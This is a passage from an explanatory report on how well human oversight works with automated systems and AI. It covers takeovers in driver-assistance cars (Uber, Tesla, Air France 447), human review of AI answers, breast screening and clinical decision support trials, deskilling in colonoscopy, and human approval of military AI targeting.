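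Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time. An earlier review of 17 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, also considered ten seconds adequate, and another review found that less than seven was too little for a fully distracted driver. But Merat's drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

The regulation allows for drivers who don't respond within those ten seconds. The system has to keep driving safely while it waits, and it has to brake or swerve by itself if another car suddenly cuts in. If the driver never responds and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about another 117 metres to stop from 110 km/h. In total it travels about 420 metres from the first warning to standstill, with the system in control throughout.

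This protects a driver who is slow or asleep, provided that the system detects that the driver needs to take over. If it fails to detect that fog has obscured its cameras' view, it issues no transition demand and the ten seconds never start. At Level 2, the driver does not get these ten seconds and must intervene immediately, with or without a warning.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two copilots in the cockpit announced within seconds that he had the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it flying. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,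 killing all 228 people on board.

France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their 2012 final report that the crew never recognised the stall. The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the problem either.

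The pilot noticed the disconnection and acted almost at once, which makes this an excellent takeover by the usual measure. But he did not understand the situation, and his first action made it worse. The crew also had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

The warnings made it harder to understand what was happening. At very low speeds the computers rejected the airspeed measurements as invalid, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Supporters of the partner view could reasonably call this a failure of observability. Those who hold the backup view could point out that three trained pilots had over two minutes and didn't work it out, which is a discouraging precedent for proposals to fly airliners with one pilot.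 But an aircraft can't stop in flight, so removing the crew would have required automation that could fly without reliable speed readings, and the A330's autopilot, which was conventional software, couldn't do that.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path.

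The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to stop the car from reacting to false alarms, and an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. No one can take over that quickly, and even the fastest average takeover in the experiments pooled by Zhang and colleagues took more than three times as long.

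However, the driver was supposed to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her. She had been looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber, which had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The company could review recordings of its drivers but rarely did. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

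Better alerts would have helped only if the software had correctly identified what its sensors detected. The backup view explains this crash better, because Uber relied on one person to stay alert on a familiar route where the car usually drove without help.

### Crashes with Tesla's driver assistance

In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, finished an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. In 211 of the 467 crashes it grouped by type, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, nearly twice the average takeover time.

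These drivers evidently had time to act but did not. Experiments that sound an alarm and then time the response can't measure this problem, because the alarm prompts people to look up. Without an alarm, takeover time includes the time the driver takes to notice that something is wrong, which can easily be longer than the rest of the takeover.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. The inquiry concerns its performance in fog, sun glare and airborne dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. A separate function is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

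NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's records, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

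Tesla started work on an improved detection function in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash. The company concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In 2025 it said a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had this update. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes, so nine is probably a minimum.

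The most recent step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. It asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before it disengages. It also requests any research on drivers' reaction times and sets a deadline of 12 August. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) notes that the analysis could end in a recall, but in July the agency still described the defect as alleged.

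One of the questions concerns a 2024 software update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had reasons, such as too many false alarms. But in the takeover experiments, drivers who received only a visual request responded about 1.4 seconds later than those who heard or felt one. A car at 110 km/h travels 43 metres in that time. The experiments were few and didn't test Tesla's display, so the figure is only a rough guide to the chime's effect on response time.

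### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the car's self-driving software. Local authorities first reported that the system was active at the time of the crash, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

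However, the car's data showed that the driver had turned on FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's preliminary July report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph, according to Shepardson's Reuters article, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). Tesla's head of AI software had given much the same account in June, adding that the driver kept the accelerator pressed after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

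Anyone who blamed the software in June was probably wrong. The NTSB's findings could still change, and they show what happened to the pedal but not why. The driver may have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal, as people sometimes do in ordinary cars. If he did so because the car's behavior alarmed him, the crash would partly be a failed takeover, but nothing published so far shows that this happened.

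First reports can also miss the software's involvement. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming car, killing its driver. Police described the crash as a driver losing control, but *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told NHTSA a driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged".

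*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deaths in which federal filings listed a Tesla system as engaged. That label doesn't establish the cause of a crash. Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car at 110 km/h covers more than 900 metres in that time. The driver could have switched the system off, or overridden it as in Katy, well before the crash. The public versions of such filings are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell what the car or the driver did in the final seconds.

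### Watching the driver

One way to make handovers safer is to check that the driver is ready for them. Older systems measured force on the steering wheel, which is a poor sign of attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually cleared the warning in about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which they could do without looking up.

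Cameras that track the eyes and head are better, and many newer cars have them. These cameras can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris suggests that even people who notice the basic facts may fail to understand them.

It is uncertain how much Level 2 systems distract drivers. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the research in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* because its findings were mixed. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, while others had not. Drivers' mental workload was sometimes about the same as in manual driving.

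Level 3 needs a different kind of monitoring, since drivers may look away from the road. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that they are still available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If these are missing, the car warns the driver, and after at most another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. The rule should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, though this could take most of a minute. It doesn't require the driver to know anything about the traffic.

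Advertising can undo some of the benefit of monitoring. NHTSA asked Tesla about 15 public statements on FSD. In one, a user asked whether he could text while the system drove, and Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk praised a video of a driver making espresso at the wheel. Tesla's formal position is that drivers must pay full attention at all times.

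Two-thirds of the more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed in ten countries thought that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measured opinions rather than crashes, but the specialists' view fits NHTSA's findings about inattentive Autopilot drivers.

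### Cars that stop themselves

A car that can bring itself to a safe state doesn't need anyone to take over quickly. This is the strongest safeguard when a driver is asleep, ill or slow to respond. It works less well if the car stops in a motorway lane, because drivers approaching from behind may then have to take control of their own cars in time to avoid it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the system must be able to change lanes and find a clear space when its sensors may already be impaired.

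Self-stopping also can't correct a failure that the car doesn't detect. In the FSD crashes in poor visibility, the system often didn't detect that its cameras were impaired, so nothing would have triggered even a better stopping manoeuvre. In the Uber crash, nothing would have triggered one until the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

Level 3 cars can stop themselves and let the driver look away, but makers have been slow to sell them. Honda leased 100 in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz's system could drive at up to 95 km/h on German motorways in 2025 under restricted conditions, but the company then turned back towards Level 2. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" driving in 2028, beginning with an electric Cadillac. Regulators seem to be moving faster than the market. A UN vehicle standards forum approved new rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according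 to Claims Journal.

Other companies have removed the handover to a driver. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). This design removes the risk that a passenger will take over too late, but it also means that nobody on board can steer or brake if the AI makes a mistake it doesn't detect.

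### Help from a remote operator

Remote operators of driverless taxis can help a stuck car in two ways. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from a distance. In *remote assistance*, the car's software keeps driving and the person only advises it, for example by confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way around a parked lorry.

Remote driving has all the problems of an ordinary handover and adds a connection delay. If the video and command delays total half a second, a car at 110 km/h travels another 15 metres before it responds. The remote driver also can't feel the car move and may have been looking at a different vehicle a moment earlier.

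Remote assistance avoids most of this because the car normally slows or stops before anyone answers. A remote operator who needs 30 seconds to understand the scene may hold up traffic, but the delay shouldn't cause a collision if the car has stopped somewhere safe. The operator can therefore solve the problem without rushing, which Bainbridge thought people did well. Remote assistance can't prevent a crash that happens before the car asks for help.

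Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting the company's cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. At 3 percent, an average of 30 cars in a fleet of 1,000 would need help at once, and a company might employ 50 people per shift to cover busy periods. If a power cut stopped 300 cars together, those 50 people would have six cars each. Waymo ran into this problem during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive, so a better solution would be cars that can get past a dead traffic light by themselves, or at least wait somewhere that doesn't block an ambulance.

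## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Operators check an AI's answers far more often than they take over from it in an emergency, and they usually have more time to think when checking. Even with that time, a careful reviewer can make a good AI's results worse.

### When review helps

Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time, and its reviewer fixes 60 percent of its errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 500 errors. The reviewer fixes 300 of them but spoils 475 of the 9,500 correct answers. Together they get 93.25 percent of cases right, which is worse than the AI alone.

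If the AI is right only 80 percent of the time, the same reviewer fixes 1,200 errors and changes 400 correct answers to wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 88 percent.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Review helps only if the reviewer fixes more answers than he or she spoils, which happens when (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *as*. The reviewer in this example is 12 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one. Review therefore helps only until the AI reaches about 92 percent accuracy, because above that level its correct answers outnumber its errors by more than 12 to 1.

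| AI alone | After this reviewer | Share of correct answers a reviewer could spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 15% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 93.25% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 94.65% | 0.6% |

The rates at which a reviewer overrides the AI and catches its errors would probably change as the AI improved. People might learn to override it less often, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

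The formula also counts all errors as equally bad. If the 300 errors the reviewer fixed were missed cancers, and the 475 errors the reviewer introduced only led to an extra scan, the review would be well worth doing. In this example, the review does as much good as harm if the errors fixed are, on average, about 1.6 times as serious as the errors introduced.

### What experiments on pairs found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

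On average, a person and an AI together did better than a person alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When people were better than the AI to begin with, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was 73 percent accurate on both, and the researchers used the same interface and recruited from the same pool of people.

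| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the review formula, people must have fixed at least 63 percent of the AI's errors to gain 17 points on the bird photographs. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also fixed some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, pairs could stop outperforming the AI alone as it becomes better at the task than its operators, even if the operators are as careful as before.

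In more than 95 percent of the systems these experiments tested, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Pairs did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. Much safety-critical review is a choice between fixed options, such as whether to recall a patient.

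Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI sets a demanding standard, because an employer may not know beforehand which is better. The comparison also leaves out tasks that neither can do alone. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or cockpit.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

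The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the two analyses show the same main pattern, even though they draw on different experiments and kinds of AI. In the newer analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Combining judgements or delegating them

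A hospital could try to prevent a reviewer's mistakes by letting software make the final decision. The software could combine the doctor's answer with the AI's, or delegate each case to one of them. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues analysed both methods mathematically in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) and found serious problems with each.

Predictions are calibrated for a group of cases if the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs in that group. A doctor who gives every patient a 10 percent chance of cancer may be calibrated for the clinic as a whole, but a doctor who is calibrated separately for smokers and non-smokers knows more about each patient's risk. Ideally, a person and an AI working together would keep all the finer knowledge of this kind that each has alone.

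Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the combining methods they studied keep the AI's calibration but generally lose the person's. These methods use the AI's probabilities but only a single answer from the person, so they treat a doctor's answer of "malignant" the same whether she is 55 percent sure or 95 percent sure. She could also report her confidence, but people are usually poor at estimating it.

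Combining a person's judgment with an AI's can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI estimates the chance of cancer at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The doctor also says "cancer", which she does for 80 percent of patients who have it and 20 percent of those who don't. One standard method multiplies the AI's odds by 4 (80/20), giving 16 to 1, or 94 percent. This is correct if the doctor and the AI rely on independent evidence. If both relied on the same shadow on a scan, her agreement adds little and the true figure may still be close to 80 percent.

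The researchers found signs of this problem when they combined a model's answers with those of real people who had looked at the same pictures. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined result. The best-calibrated model did produce the best result in a second test, on skin lesions, where the model saw the image and a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Combining answers therefore seems most promising when the person and the AI know different things.

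Delegating each case to either the person or the AI avoids mixing their judgements, but the software that assigns the cases has to predict which of them will do better on each one. Take a type of scan that the AI reads correctly 85 percent of the time. A doctor is right 95 percent of the time if she knows something useful about the patient's history and 70 percent if she doesn't. If she knows something useful about half the patients, her average is 82.5 percent, so software that has only the scans will send them all to the AI. Giving her just the patients she knows about, and the AI the rest, would raise accuracy to 90 percent, but the software can't identify those patients from the scans.

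The doctor could pick those cases herself, but the result would again depend on how well she judges when to overrule the AI. The mathematics also assumes that people's underlying judgements are calibrated, and they often aren't. It shows the limits of some common methods but doesn't rule out a successful team.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Results from real patient care look better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones.

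| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter because they tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 12 percent fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it narrowly did so.

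Most of the improvement in detection came from finding extra cancers at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 1.4, while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra tumours may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found years later, when they were harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

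The Swedish trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 cases, an AI alone found a larger share of cancers than the first reader, the second reader or their final joint decision. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, but would have recalled 6.5 percent of women instead of 5.5 percent. The Swedish radiologists may still have prevented false alarms or caught cancers that the AI scored as low-risk, but only a trial with an AI-only group could measure that.

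### Why the laboratory results look worse

The Swedish trial and the laboratory studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The trial roughly compared pairs with people working alone, and the meta-analyses also found that pairs did better in that comparison. The meta-analyses' disappointing result came from comparing pairs with the AI alone, which the trial did not do.

Some laboratory studies found that AI made radiologists worse at detecting cancer, including studies in which researchers deliberately chose cases the AI got wrong. But the laboratory setting can change how radiologists read scans. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

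| | Cancers detected | Healthy cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The same mammograms in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| In the laboratory, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| In the laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. This apparent harm may have come from the AI pulling them back towards their usual standard, since the researchers had set it to behave like radiologists in ordinary screening. Without AI, the radiologists had raised false alarms on a third of the healthy cases, which no screening programme could tolerate. They were probably more suspicious than usual because so many of the images showed cancer.

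The way people and AI divide the work could explain some of the remaining difference. In most laboratory experiments, a person sees the AI's answer to every case and then decides whether to accept it. In the Swedish trial, the AI also determined which mammograms needed a second reader. It ranked tens of thousands of images, and the radiologists spent more of their time on those most likely to show cancer. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement, its results don't separate the benefit of this sorting from the benefit of the AI's marks on the images.

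Another arrangement keeps the readers independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. Radiologists who don't see the AI's result can't be reassured when the AI flags nothing, but two people still have to read every image.

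### Doctors using language models

In mammography the AI has one well-defined task, while a language model may advise on a patient's entire care. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent.

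In several newer studies, the AI reviews the clinician's work and the clinician decides which corrections to accept. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. About half of the clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians with access made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in diagnostic errors amounts to one fewer error for about every 18 visits.

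Penda had to redesign the tool before it worked this well. Clinicians using the first version had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The new version ran in the background and checked each part of the patient's record as the clinician finished it. It showed a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge.

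The timing of the checks also mattered. Penda had considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Clinicians would have learned to ignore red alerts if they saw too many, so the developers made the tool more lenient about minor gaps in a patient's history. The benefit grew after managers began encouraging people to use the tool.

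Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which is a reason for caution. Another is that the doctors who counted the errors were reading the clinicians' notes, so a tool that improves the notes could appear to improve care more than it does. Of the patients treated with AI, 3.8 percent said they felt no better, compared with 4.3 percent of those treated without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

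Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

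A large benefit to patients within two weeks is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

In 1,000 cases where the AI had raised a red alert, experts considered its advice mostly or completely safe and appropriate 92 percent of the time. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20 percent of cases, followed it partly in 57 percent, and rejected it in the rest. The experts thought the clinicians' decisions were justified in just 28 percent of cases. In these clinics, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

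Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found the opposite weakness in Nigeria, where the advice itself was less useful. Health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor independently examined and treated the same patients, and later judged both versions of each plan without being told which was which.

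The health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients after using it. But the doctors who had seen the patients found at least one error in about 64 percent of the original plans, and the revised plans were hardly better. They left out needed medicines slightly less often but included more tests that the doctors thought useless.

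The AI's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones. Reviewers who can't tell good advice from bad will make about as many answers worse as better, even if they read carefully.

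University doctors reviewed only the written plans for 59 patients, selected because the plans looked harmful or had changed a lot. They found errors in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised plans than of the originals. The doctors who had treated those patients saw an improvement of only 4 points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the university doctors may have understood long-term risks better, especially from high blood pressure, or that the treating doctors may have known more about what their patients would do. Studies that judge AI by the notes, including the first one at Penda, may therefore overstate its benefit.

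The AI in Nigeria also had little independent evidence. It read what the health worker had written, so it could not pick up a symptom the worker had missed. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

Stronger models would probably give better advice than the ones used in Kenya and Nigeria. But they could still only use the information someone had recorded, and clinicians in Kenya were already declining much of the good advice they received.

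### Skill after months and years with AI

Even if an operator and an AI perform well together in their first year, the operator may gradually become less able to correct the AI. This decline would be harder to notice than a driver losing track of the traffic during a single drive.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, as reported by HMP Global Learning Network). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon called this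 the first real-world data that might indicate that using AI makes doctors less skilled at diagnostic colonoscopy.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The clinics may also have changed other routines at the same time. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said that his detection rate could vary by 8 percent or more by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for the pooled figures, since their confidence interval excludes zero.

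In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
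|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. A habit of waiting for the AI to mark something could carry over to the next patient but still fade within weeks.

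The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a serious loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows for a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. A few of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase.

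AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. In the first Penda study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response included a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts. These clinicians may have become better at their work, or learned to write notes that triggered fewer red alerts.

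Pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

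This fits Bainbridge's point about fading knowledge better than her point about fading physical skill. Finding a polyp is probably more like the thinking tasks in flying than like handling the controls, because it depends on where the doctor looks and what seems suspicious. The comparison is loose, though, because the pilots learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, while some doctors now training with AI may never work without it for long.

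### Practising without the AI

The obvious remedy is to have operators do some of the work unaided, as both Bainbridge and Mitchell's group recommend. There is little direct evidence on how much practice is enough.

The Polish results give some reason to doubt that occasional unaided cases are enough. Those doctors were still performing colonoscopies without AI, and they found fewer adenomas in those procedures. If the AI caused the fall, doctors may need longer periods without it, or feedback on what they missed. Casner's findings also suggest that practice should exercise judgement as well as manual skill. For example, a pilot could hand-fly an approach without the map display, instead of only holding the aircraft steady while the computer navigates.

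Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss adenomas that AI would have helped them find. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A doctor with the same results who worked without AI in one colonoscopy out of ten would miss adenomas in about 1.4 more patients per 100 than if they always used it. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so practising without it would cause them to miss almost no additional adenomas.

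Doctors can practise on recorded cases and simulators without risk to patients. A recording lets a doctor practise spotting a polyp, but not choosing where to point the camera. Hospitals could also build practice into routine work. When AI acts as an independent third reader, radiologists keep using their skills because they read every mammogram without its help, but the hospital gives up most of the time that AI could have saved.

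## Whether human approval is a real check on military AI

An officer who approves a missile strike can't undo it, whereas a clinician who accepts bad advice from an AI may be able to correct the mistake at the next visit. Armed forces that use AI to find targets therefore promise that a person will decide. In March 2026, eleven days into the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI analysed large volumes of data within seconds but that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

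That can be true even if the approval never stops a mistake. To act as a real check, the approving officer needs

- enough time to examine the case,
- information that doesn't come from the AI or the data it used,
- authority to refuse, and
- knowledge of where the AI tends to fail.

If an AI proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong because a database is out of date, an officer who can consult only that database will probably approve all ten, even with a whole day to spend on each target. An officer with fresh satellite photographs could catch the errors, but not at a rate of one target a minute. Knowing how the AI fails would help this officer decide which targets to spend the most time on.

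Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who favour human control often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. He was right, but few officers who approve an AI's recommendations are in his position.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

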